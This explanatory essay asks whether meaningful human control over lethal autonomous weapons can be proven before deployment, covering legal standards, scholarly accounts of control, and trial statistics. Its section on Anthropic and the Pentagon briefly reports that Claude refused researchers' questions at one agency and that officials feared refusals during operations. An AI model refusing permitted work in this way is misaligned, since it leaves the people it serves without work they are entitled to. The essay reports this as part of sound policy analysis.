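# Whether meaningful human control can be demonstrated before lethal autonomous weapons are deployed

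## What is meaningful human control over a weapon?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems, which fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a person might be too slow. A few weapons go further and search an area for targets. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Many of those governments, the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups hold that autonomous weapons must stay under human control.

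Some people draw a further rule from that position, the evidence requirement, under which a state may deploy an autonomous weapon only after it has shown that people control it. Deployment means issuing the weapon to forces for use in operations, not developing or testing it. Whether any state could satisfy this rule depends on what kind of control it must show. The usual term is "meaningful human control", which roughly means enough human involvement for people to foresee, limit and answer for a weapon's attacks. Governments and scholars disagree about how much is enough, and some of their disagreements affect what would count as proof.

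### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision-support systems

The word "autonomous" has had two official meanings. The British Ministry of Defence reserved it for machines "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets that definition. The US Department of Defense looked only at function and called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch adopted much the same test, as did the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), provisionally. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft its members have been working on, sensibly counts a weapon as autonomous even if a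 person set the description of its targets beforehand, since a person always does.

The functional test is broad. It covers Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, and arguably landmines. It excludes the armed drones of the past two decades, because remote crews fly them and decide on every use of a weapon. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to people but do not attack. These systems are clearly distinct from autonomous weapons in principle, because no weapon fires unless a person acts. The difference can be small in practice, because a person who approves every proposal within a second adds little control.

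Consider a hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target. A commander decides to use it and limits it to a 5 km by 5 km box and a search time of 40 minutes. It attacks what it classifies as an armoured vehicle. An operator supervises it while it runs and can abort an attack. The munition is still autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Some real weapons can search for much longer. Israel's Harpy NG, which hunts for enemy radars, can stay over its assigned area for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. The hypothetical munition's operating conditions include the box, the time limit and the type of target, along with the terrain, weather and enemy behaviour for which its owners have tested and approved it.

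Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A human *in* the loop must act before each attack. A human *on* the loop watches and can step in. A human *out of* the loop has no part in the attack after activating the weapon. A drone crew is in the loop, and the munition's operator is on it. If the enemy jams the radio link that carries the abort command, the operator is out of the loop. These terms describe a person's position but not whether the person understands anything about the attack. This is one reason UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, preferred the word "control" to the "somewhat ambiguous" loop.

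### The law that an attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon, old or new. Three of its rules carry most of the argument:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attackers expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
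- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

Distinction depends partly on whether the loitering munition's software can tell a bus from an armoured vehicle. Proportionality depends on who is near the vehicle when the munition strikes and on the military advantage of destroying it at that moment. Precautions include the commander's choice of area and time, and possibly the operator's chance to call off the attack.

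Engineers can measure how often software confuses a bus with a tank, but proportionality is hard to measure this way because no formula fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and states weigh the factors differently. Under the experts' draft, IHL obliges states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A state that adopts a new weapon is supposed to carry out a weapons review, a legal check on whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends heavily on what the people around it will know and do.

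### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The paper criticised an inconsistency in British policy. A minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step. It considered this "entirely legal" provided that someone could show that the system had properly assessed the legal principles. This condition already called for some kind of proof, but about the machine rather than human control over it.

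Article 36 objected that software testing could not replace people, because the law rests on people who make moral judgements and could choose to do otherwise. It also saw that "human control" alone guarantees almost nothing, since somebody sets the parameters of every mission, even for a weapon that does everything else. In its account, control is meaningful when three conditions are met. People must have adequate information about the target area, why a given object is being treated as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

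These requirements apply to *individual attacks*, so whether the loitering munition meets them depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the commander has taken a positive action, but without information about any specific vehicle, because the munition has not yet found one. If it begins when the munition turns towards a vehicle, no person has started it, and the operator has only refrained from stopping it. Article 36 accepted that one attack may cover several target objects, but it ruled out a weapon that makes multiple attacks when each needs a separate, timely assessment of target, context and effects. A state trying to prove control by this standard would first have to define what counts as one attack.

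Other users of the phrase soon dropped "over individual attacks", and in 2014 UNIDIR was asking whether people meant control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, acknowledges that the phrase is vague. They took "meaningful" mainly as a signal that governments still have to agree on the content. They started from two premises that few people reject: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding why, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

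### Informed decisions and a tested weapon

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, began with weapons to which almost nobody objects and asked how people control them. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and depends wholly on sensors and computers for a picture of the target. Compare a person in a room who presses a button each time a light comes on, and so fires a weapon. Both respond to a machine's signal. The pilot, however, combines it with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. From such cases they drew three conditions:

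1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had the training to control it.

CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) added to the third condition that the testing should take place "in a realistic operating environment", a detail that matters for proof.

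A state could gather evidence on the third condition before deployment. For the munition, this would include results from trials on armoured vehicles and on things that resemble them, in terrain like that of the intended box, and records of what operators learned about the weapon's weaknesses. The first two conditions concern a decision that nobody has yet made, so the state can show at most that its procedures, displays and training make an informed decision likely, and that commanders in exercises had adequate information when they decided.

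Horowitz and Scharre do not require an abort function. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014 that commanders need full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending an attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a catapult stone in flight. A trained user who understands how a missile will behave can control it even though it cannot turn back. So a munition might pass their test because of what the commander knew at launch, even if its operator proved too slow to stop a mistaken attack.

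Horowitz and Scharre derived their conditions from accepted practice, so accepted practice meets them, and a new weapon that resembles accepted ones starts with an advantage. Roff and Moyes left open how much weight current practice should carry. Horowitz and Scharre also left open what control is for. Some people regard it as a means of complying with IHL, while others regard it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could comply with IHL and still be unacceptable. Proof that a weapon produces lawful results could be enough for the first group but not for the second.

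### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, give a more demanding account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in need outside and recognises the duty to help, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition because the process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as part of the process through which people act, so the weapon must also respond to reasons.

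They call this condition *tracking* and spell it out with conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a soldier relies on a system to learn whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if two things hold:

- if no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were;
- if children were present, the system would indicate it.

The system's behaviour must respond to the facts and also follow the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that the system would act differently if those reasons were different. It must do so "demonstrably and verifiably", so the definition of control itself requires evidence.

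Tracking is hard to demonstrate because the claim concerns what would happen in other circumstances, which a good record does not establish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that accurately separated wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, a munition could hit every tank in a desert trial by picking out large hot objects on open ground. To show tracking, testers would need cases in which the weapon should hold back, such as a bus with a hot engine, a tank whose crew is surrendering, or a tank beside a full school. Nobody can test all such cases, and the two philosophers accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

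The companion condition, *tracing*, requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Their example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. Responsibility for a strike by the munition could likewise lie with the commander who launched it, or with an engineer who misunderstood its limits and approved it for use. A state would have to show that a particular person knew what the munition could and could not do and had the power to act on that knowledge, which a signature on an approval form would not establish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the knowledge or capacity to control a system may be unfair and may fail in court.

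The account is more permissive than it looks. The reasons that a weapon tracks may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator, so a weapon with nobody on the loop could in principle qualify. Trials cannot determine whose reasons count, because that is a moral and political question. A weapon under meaningful human control may also still serve a bad end.

### Control that varies with the weapon

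Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think it is a mistake to look for a single standard of meaningful human control. They consider the Dutch government's approach, under which commanders exercise sufficient control when they plan an attack, too loose for a weapon that loiters while the scene below changes. A ban on all autonomy would cover Iron Dome, whose autonomy in intercepting rockets has drawn little objection. In their view, any human role must allow people to catch failures before civilians suffer, ensure that someone is criminally answerable if the weapon does what would be a war crime, and keep decisions over life with moral agents.

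How much control this takes depends on *what* the weapon attacks and whether it is defending or attacking, *where* it operates, and *how* it works, including whether it learns, swarms or loiters. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
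4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks within limits that humans set at the outset, with no further human involvement.

The first two levels are the default. Any level with less human control needs an internationally agreed exception, and the fifth is not enough unless limits on space and time are so tight that the human is really choosing the target. They suggest that level four might be enough for purely defensive weapons that target only objects, such as incoming shells. They distrust it for other uses, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

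The loitering munition sits at level four because it is an offensive weapon, its targets have crews, and it loiters. On this account, even if a state proved that the operator stops every mistaken attack in trials, it would not have shown meaningful human control, because a veto is the wrong kind of control for this weapon. Even over empty desert, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a human to approve each attack, so that someone can check whether the people in the vehicle are already out of the fight. Their nearest real example is Brimstone, a British missile that can look for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its user. An early version worked only in that mode. The Royal Air Force found that version incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had it modified so that a person could pick the target by laser.

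The state must therefore prove that it has classified the weapon correctly, meaning that the weapon has the purpose, setting and capabilities that its permitted level of control assumes, and will still have them when it is used. The state must also show that the remaining human role is real. For this, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for displays that people can understand, an explanation of why the machine proposes a target, and training in how the machine is likely to fail.

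### The official phrases

Governments have mostly used looser terms than "meaningful human control". A 2012 US defence directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. Judgment is easier to provide than control, because a commander can exercise it once, before launch, and have no control over the weapon afterwards. A developer must prove that the design allows the appropriate level of judgment, but the phrase does not specify what that level is.

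The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 combines the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also lists measures that a state could document: that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, that they have limited its targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. The hypothetical munition does well on much of that list because of its box, its 40 minutes, its single class of target and its abort function, but the state would still need evidence that the munition's effects are foreseeable. The munition could therefore come close to passing under the draft's wording, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it. Some governments want that wording to require no more than existing law. In a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegation stated its understanding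 that the references to control and human judgment in the experts' final report of 2026 create no legal standard beyond IHL and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

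## Why should deployment wait for evidence?

A state could accept a standard of human control, deploy a weapon, and learn from its use whether people really do control it. Supporters of the evidence requirement want the state to find out first. Their argument is spread across UN reports, campaign papers and research on algorithms. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can undo a wrongful death, and many of those who die never accepted the risk.
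2. A person's presence does not show that the person controls the weapon.
3. The state that wants to deploy the weapon has most of the information about it, or can get it.
4. A weapon is hard to withdraw once it is in service.
5. Those who impose a grave and irreversible risk on others, and are best placed to find out how large it is, should bear the burden of proof.

The conclusion is the evidence requirement. Facts could refute any of the first four premises, although calling a death "wrongful" and giving weight to consent are moral judgements. The fifth premise is a moral principle that no trial could confirm.

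Heyns (2013), an independent expert on unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, put most of these points to the Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He called for a pause and placed the "onus" on those who wish to deploy such weapons to make the case for specific uses.

### Irreversible harm and consent

Heyns expected autonomous weapons to shift the risk of war, at least initially, onto the other side's fighters and civilians. Civilians inside the hypothetical loitering munition's 5 km box have not consented to the risk that its software will mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle. This argument is harder to apply to enemy soldiers, because the law already permits attacks on them. It applies to them mainly once they are wounded or surrendering.

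The case for requiring evidence of human control before deployment depends on doubt about that control as well as on irreversible harm. If the harm were enough to justify the requirement, it would stop the deployment of almost any weapon. Artillery also kills people who never accepted the risk, yet no army has to prove human control over every shell. Supporters of the requirement can answer that a gunner chooses where to aim and that armies can measure how far shells stray. With an autonomous munition, part of the targeting happens after launch, and it is in doubt whether people control that part.

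Holding a weapon back can also lead to deaths, which are just as permanent. Heyns took this seriously, noting that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, that a robot could wait to be fired upon before it shot, and that states might even have a duty to use machines that followed the law better than people do. The evidence requirement is compatible with all of this, but a state may not rely on the expected benefit until it has grounds for expecting it.

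Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives a reason to care about those grounds even when nothing goes wrong. She describes a soldier who correctly takes a person for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping that person. The charity also helps fighters, so the soldier is right by luck, and Devitt holds that the protection of civilians should not depend on luck. By the same reasoning, an army that deploys an untested munition and harms no civilians has been lucky rather than careful. Her approach can also favour autonomy, since she sees a reason to consider using a machine if it could know more than a person in time to prevent harm.

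### What a person's presence proves

A supervisor with the power to override a weapon may be unable to use it in practice. Heyns pointed out that a machine can decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may have no practical way to see, and he regarded such a supervisor as effectively out of the loop. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, told a British parliamentary committee that the test is whether human control is "genuine or illusory". Operators may trust the software too much, or events may move so fast that they feel they have no choice. Enemark also worried about designs that let a person hand a critical function to the software with the flick of a switch, because control that is so easy to give away is worth less. An operator might use such a weapon correctly throughout a trial and then hand control to the software in combat.

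The premise is only that an operator's presence does not prove control. The munition's operator may be quite good at stopping wrong attacks, and experiments can measure how good. If they showed that trained people usually succeed, the evidence requirement would be fairly easy to meet.

Ben Green argued in 2022 that an institution that wants to rely on human oversight of an algorithm should first show that the oversight works. He was writing about government algorithms rather than weapons, and his principle is easier to extend to weapons than the testing it requires. A welfare office can test its staff on real past cases, but an army preparing for its next war has to guess what cases it will face.

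### Who has the information, and who can act on it

Heyns described weapons reviews as "internal introspection, not external inspection", and nobody can oblige a state to publish the results. People living in the area where a munition operates cannot find out how the army tested it, let alone run their own trials. A rule that allowed deployment until outsiders proved a lack of control would therefore require proof from people who cannot get it.

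People with access to information about a weapon may still not understand it. Heyns doubted that any single person would understand how all the components of a lethal autonomous weapon interact. The manufacturer may know the software best, while the army may know the terrain and the enemy best. Even so, only the state can order trials and make the manufacturer's data a condition of purchase. This makes the evidence requirement awkward, because the state that produces the evidence also wants the weapon.

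The claim that weapons are hard to withdraw has more mixed support. Heyns recalled that armed forces first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out attacks with them, until the military advantage became too tempting. He also cited David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people know too little about a technology to regulate it early, and that vested interests may prevent regulation later. These are reasons to expect restraint to erode, but they are weaker evidence that an army would keep a weapon it knew to be faulty. The Royal Air Force, after all, had the early Brimstone missile modified.

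States have also given up whole classes of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) draws on the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but states agreed to those only after the weapons had killed and maimed many civilians. An army could probably correct a software fault in the munition much faster, if it noticed the fault. Withdrawing the munition would be much harder if the army's war plans had come to depend on it.

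The argument for waiting assumes that a weapon is hard to withdraw once deployed. If withdrawal were easy, the state could still bear the burden of proof but meet it after deployment, by issuing a few munitions for a remote area and recalling them at the first failure. The argument also doesn't settle how much proof is enough. Demanding certainty would amount to a ban, since no trial provides it, while an official's signature would prove almost nothing. It seems reasonable to require more proof where a mistake would kill more people, so a weapon that hunts vehicles near villages would need more than one that fires at rockets over open sea.

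### Questions for a weapons review

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) tried to turn the demand for control into something that officials could examine. Some states at the CCW wanted a new legal duty of human control, while others thought that existing weapons reviews would do. Article 36 argued that each needs the other. A review checks a weapon against the law as it stands, so without a duty of control the reviewers have no specific basis for asking about it. With that duty in place, they would ask questions in four areas:

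- *The technology.* Are the parts that identify, select and attack targets predictable and reliable enough, and can people see how the weapon sorts objects into categories?
- *The user's information.* What else, including people, fits the "target profile", meaning the sensor data that the weapon takes as the sign of a target? Are the area and duration limited enough for a commander to judge the attacks that may follow, and to judge whether the situation might change in the meantime?
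- *Intervention.* How long can the weapon run, and how many times can it attack? Does it report back enough for a commander to decide whether it should continue, and can the commander switch it off or change its limits?
- *Accountability.* Do the weapon and its procedures allow for command responsibility, and is someone also answerable for its technical performance?

The answers affect one another. If the munition's profile for an armoured vehicle also fits tractors and excavators, the commander would need a smaller search area or a shorter search than a narrower profile would require. Article 36 wanted reviewers to use performance data from sufficiently realistic conditions and to repeat the review whenever the system changed, even if only in its software. An armed drone that people fly today would need a new review if its owners set it to take targeting instructions from a separate computer.

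Article 36 acknowledged that its questions set no threshold for sufficient control. Two careful reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to approve the munition. The questions also include no rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear. The burden of proof settles that case, because the evidence requirement delays deployment when the result is unclear.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

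In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was negotiating a $200 million contract. It wanted to keep its safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

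TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic's argument about weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions autonomously and safely. This argument would no longer apply if later models proved reliable, so it resembles the evidence requirement. Someone can accept it with or without also believing that no machine should decide to kill, however well it performs. The Pentagon replied that private AI companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations. That reply concerns who decides, so it could be right even if Claude were unfit for such weapons.

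The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shuts the company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the ruling "completely validates the Department's position", while Anthropic said that it "respectfully disagrees" and pointed to its win in California, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

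The Pentagon also worried about Claude's reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court asked only whether that fear was reasonable. The department excluded the system because of a plausible risk, without waiting for it to fail in battle. Supporters of the evidence requirement ask for similar caution, but to protect the people a weapon might hit rather than the forces that use it.

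Claude also turned out to be hard to remove. In March, after the designation, the Washington Post described it as "deeply embedded" in military systems and still in use to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week. This partly supports the premise about withdrawal, although Claude is a general-purpose model, not a weapon.

The two rulings addressed retaliation and the Pentagon's powers over its suppliers, not whether Claude could safely select and attack targets. In October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request. They warned that the designation could discourage AI developers from setting safeguards at all, according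 to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, saying it raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Whatever the court does, a supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for requiring evidence, because the Pentagon can turn to a supplier that does not refuse.

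### A ban, a moratorium and an evidence requirement

People who want autonomous weapons held back often want different rules, which would end under different conditions.

| Rule | What it stops | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, as Human Rights Watch proposes for some weapons | Development, production and use | Only a change in the treaty |
| Moratorium, as Heyns proposed | Testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use | Agreement on a framework for these weapons |
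| Evidence requirement | Deployment | Evidence that people control the weapon under its operating conditions |

The moratorium Heyns proposed differs from an evidence requirement mainly in its treatment of testing. A summary by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) lists testing among the activities he wanted states to suspend, so an army could not run the trials that might show control over the weapon. Good results would not have ended the pause either. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes Heyns as wanting it to last "until a framework on the future of LARs has been established" ("LARs" are lethal autonomous robotics, his term for autonomous weapons). He also praised the 2012 US defence directive as "a form of moratorium", because it barred the development and fielding of these weapons unless they went through certain procedures. The directive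 is closer to an evidence requirement, though how close depends on what the procedures require.

A ban can also work alongside an evidence requirement. Suppose a treaty prohibits weapons without meaningful human control, and nobody knows whether a particular munition has it. An army would be allowed to deploy the munition if critics had to prove that control was missing, but not if the army had to prove that control existed.

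### Weapons aimed at people

Some advocates, including the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, would prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people regardless of test results. Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty that would ban weapons that select human targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. The group argues that killing people on the basis of such data violates their dignity, and that the data or the software might discriminate by race, gender or age. Tests could in principle measure whether a weapon treats some groups differently, but they could not resolve the dignity objection, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

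Heyns argued that even if autonomous weapons were proven to save lives on average, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and that if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify deployment. He described the belief behind this as the view that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Some governments agree. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says that no technical improvement can solve the problem for states with this moral concern.

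But soldiers who shell a trench do not weigh each life in it either. Defenders of the ban can reply that someone at least decided to attack those people in that place. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a small area known to hold only enemy troops has arguably decided the same thing, so the disagreement is again about when an attack begins and who starts it.

The ban on human target profiles would probably not cover the hypothetical munition, because it searches for armoured vehicles, even though it kills the soldiers inside them. Human Rights Watch would still ban it if it inherently operated without meaningful human control, and would otherwise require its users to maintain that control, so someone would have to establish which case applied.

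## Can testing show that the weapon will do what its commander expects?

Part of the evidence would have to concern the weapon itself. A commander who launches the hypothetical loitering munition expects it to attack armoured vehicles, stay inside its 5 km box, stop after 40 minutes and obey an abort command. If it does something else, the commander did not control the attack, however careful the decision to launch. According to Devitt, meaningful human control requires operators to *know* that a system is reliable and suits the place where they use it. Trials can supply some of that knowledge, but they may miss the worst failures, which may be rare and which an enemy will try to cause in a war.

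### What testers would measure

An engagement is any attack that the munition begins, and a wrong attack is an engagement of anything other than an armoured vehicle. An attack on a tank beside a full school would not count as wrong under this definition, though it could be unlawful. Testers also need to count missed targets, because a munition that never attacked anything would have a perfect record on wrong attacks.

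The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, includes two standard measures. *Precision* is the share of objects classified as targets that are targets, and *recall* is the share of real targets that the software finds. If the munition recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them, then on a range with 100 of each it would pick out 90 armoured vehicles and one civilian vehicle, a precision of about 99%. In a district with 100 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, the same software would pick out about 100 civilian vehicles for every 90 armoured ones, so more than half of its attacks would be wrong. A rate of wrong attacks therefore means little unless the state also reports what else was in the area.

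The munition's limits need separate tests. Testers would count the flights in which it left the box, attacked something outside it or kept searching after 40 minutes, and they would include flights with its satellite navigation jammed. They would send the abort command at different moments, since a munition that obeys while circling may be unable to turn away two seconds before impact. (Whether the operator would send the command in time is a question about people, and needs different experiments.)

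Self-deactivation matters most when commands cannot reach the weapon. According to Firlej and Taeihagh's *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the 2012 US directive says that a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions should end it or request human input. Testers can cut the radio link or cover a sensor and see whether the weapon does so. But the safeguard only helps if the weapon detects a problem. If its software gives a bus a very high score as a tank, the weapon will not end the engagement or request input.

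These are all measures of reliability, meaning how often the munition does what it should. Predictability is slightly different. A munition that always misses vehicles parked under trees is unreliable there, but a commander who knows this can plan around it. A munition that attacks the wrong object once in 500 engagements, for no reason anyone can find, is more reliable but less predictable. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. Testers could do this simply by having commanders write down what the munition will do in each scenario before it flies, then counting how often they were right. This may be the most direct test of control, because it measures how closely the weapon's behaviour matches the commander's expectations.

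### From simulation to an active opponent

Nobody can test every situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions among the factors that affect performance, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each produce ten billion combinations. According to the guidebook, no single test method provides enough evidence. It recommends starting with small experiments and simulations and building up to operational tests.

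Simulation is the cheapest stage of testing and covers the widest range of conditions. By the guidebook's estimate, computers can run the weapon's software through trillions of scenarios. Testers can also simulate situations they could never stage, such as an attack on a vehicle in a crowd. They would probably catch errors in the munition's logic, for instance a 40-minute clock that restarts whenever the satellite signal drops out. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If nobody modelled the heat of a bus engine after a long climb, the munition could pass every simulated encounter with a bus and still attack a real one.

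Developers may also tune their software to the test, deliberately or not. The US manual therefore requires test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. This helps only if the hidden examples differ from the training data. A classifier that has learned to pick out large hot objects on open ground would do well on hidden pictures from the same desert, just as the husky classifier would have done well on more pictures of wolves in snow.

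On a test range, the munition meets real dust, vibration and engine heat, and the abort command travels over a real radio link, so testers can check whether the simulation represented these conditions correctly. They would probably fly most trials with a recoverable version that breaks off its attack at the last moment, so only the few flights with a warhead would test the final seconds. Ranges are also simpler than battlefields. The testers usually know where every vehicle is, and the only civilians present are dummies or actors.

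In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble war, ideally against an opposing force that is free to choose its own tactics. That force might hide its vehicles, build decoys, jam the radio or feed false data to the munition. Devitt's example of a deceived tank crew shows why testers should look beyond the outcome. An enemy has tampered with the crew's data feed so that it shows civilians in front of a target. Civilians happen to be there, so the crew is right not to fire. Testers who scored only the outcome would count this as a success, even though the crew would also have held fire if the street had been empty.

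Operational tests are the most realistic stage, but they produce few results. If the munition completed 60 engagements against a live opponent without a wrong attack, testers could be confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 20. The opponents are also the state's own soldiers, acting on its guess about how a future enemy would fight. Testers can't make up for the small numbers by relying on good scores from earlier stages, because CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

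### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the munition makes a wrong attack with probability *p* in each engagement. The probability that it gets through *n* engagements without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want *n* to be large enough that a munition with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

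rounded up to the next whole number. Every one of the *n* trials must be free of failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Trials needed in 12 separate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,588 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 359,472 |

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that a munition this bad would pass the test at most one time in 20. A munition that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough.

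The twelve conditions could be three kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in clear weather and in dust. At ten flights a day, each ending in one engagement, 35,940 trials would take nearly ten years. The state could save time by spreading 2,995 trials evenly over the twelve conditions, about 250 in each. If none failed, it would have shown that the *average* failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. For any one condition, such as farmland on a clear night, it would have ruled out only a rate above roughly 1 in 84. A commander planning to use the munition in that condition would want the figure for that condition.

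A weapon that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. A munition with a true wrong-attack rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 engagements without a wrong attack. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials less than one might expect. At 90% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still takes 2,302 trials. The number depends mostly on the failure rate the state wants to rule out, and choosing that rate is partly a moral decision.

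### Decoys, new terrain and new software

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the conditions in which the army will use the munition, but neither assumption is safe.

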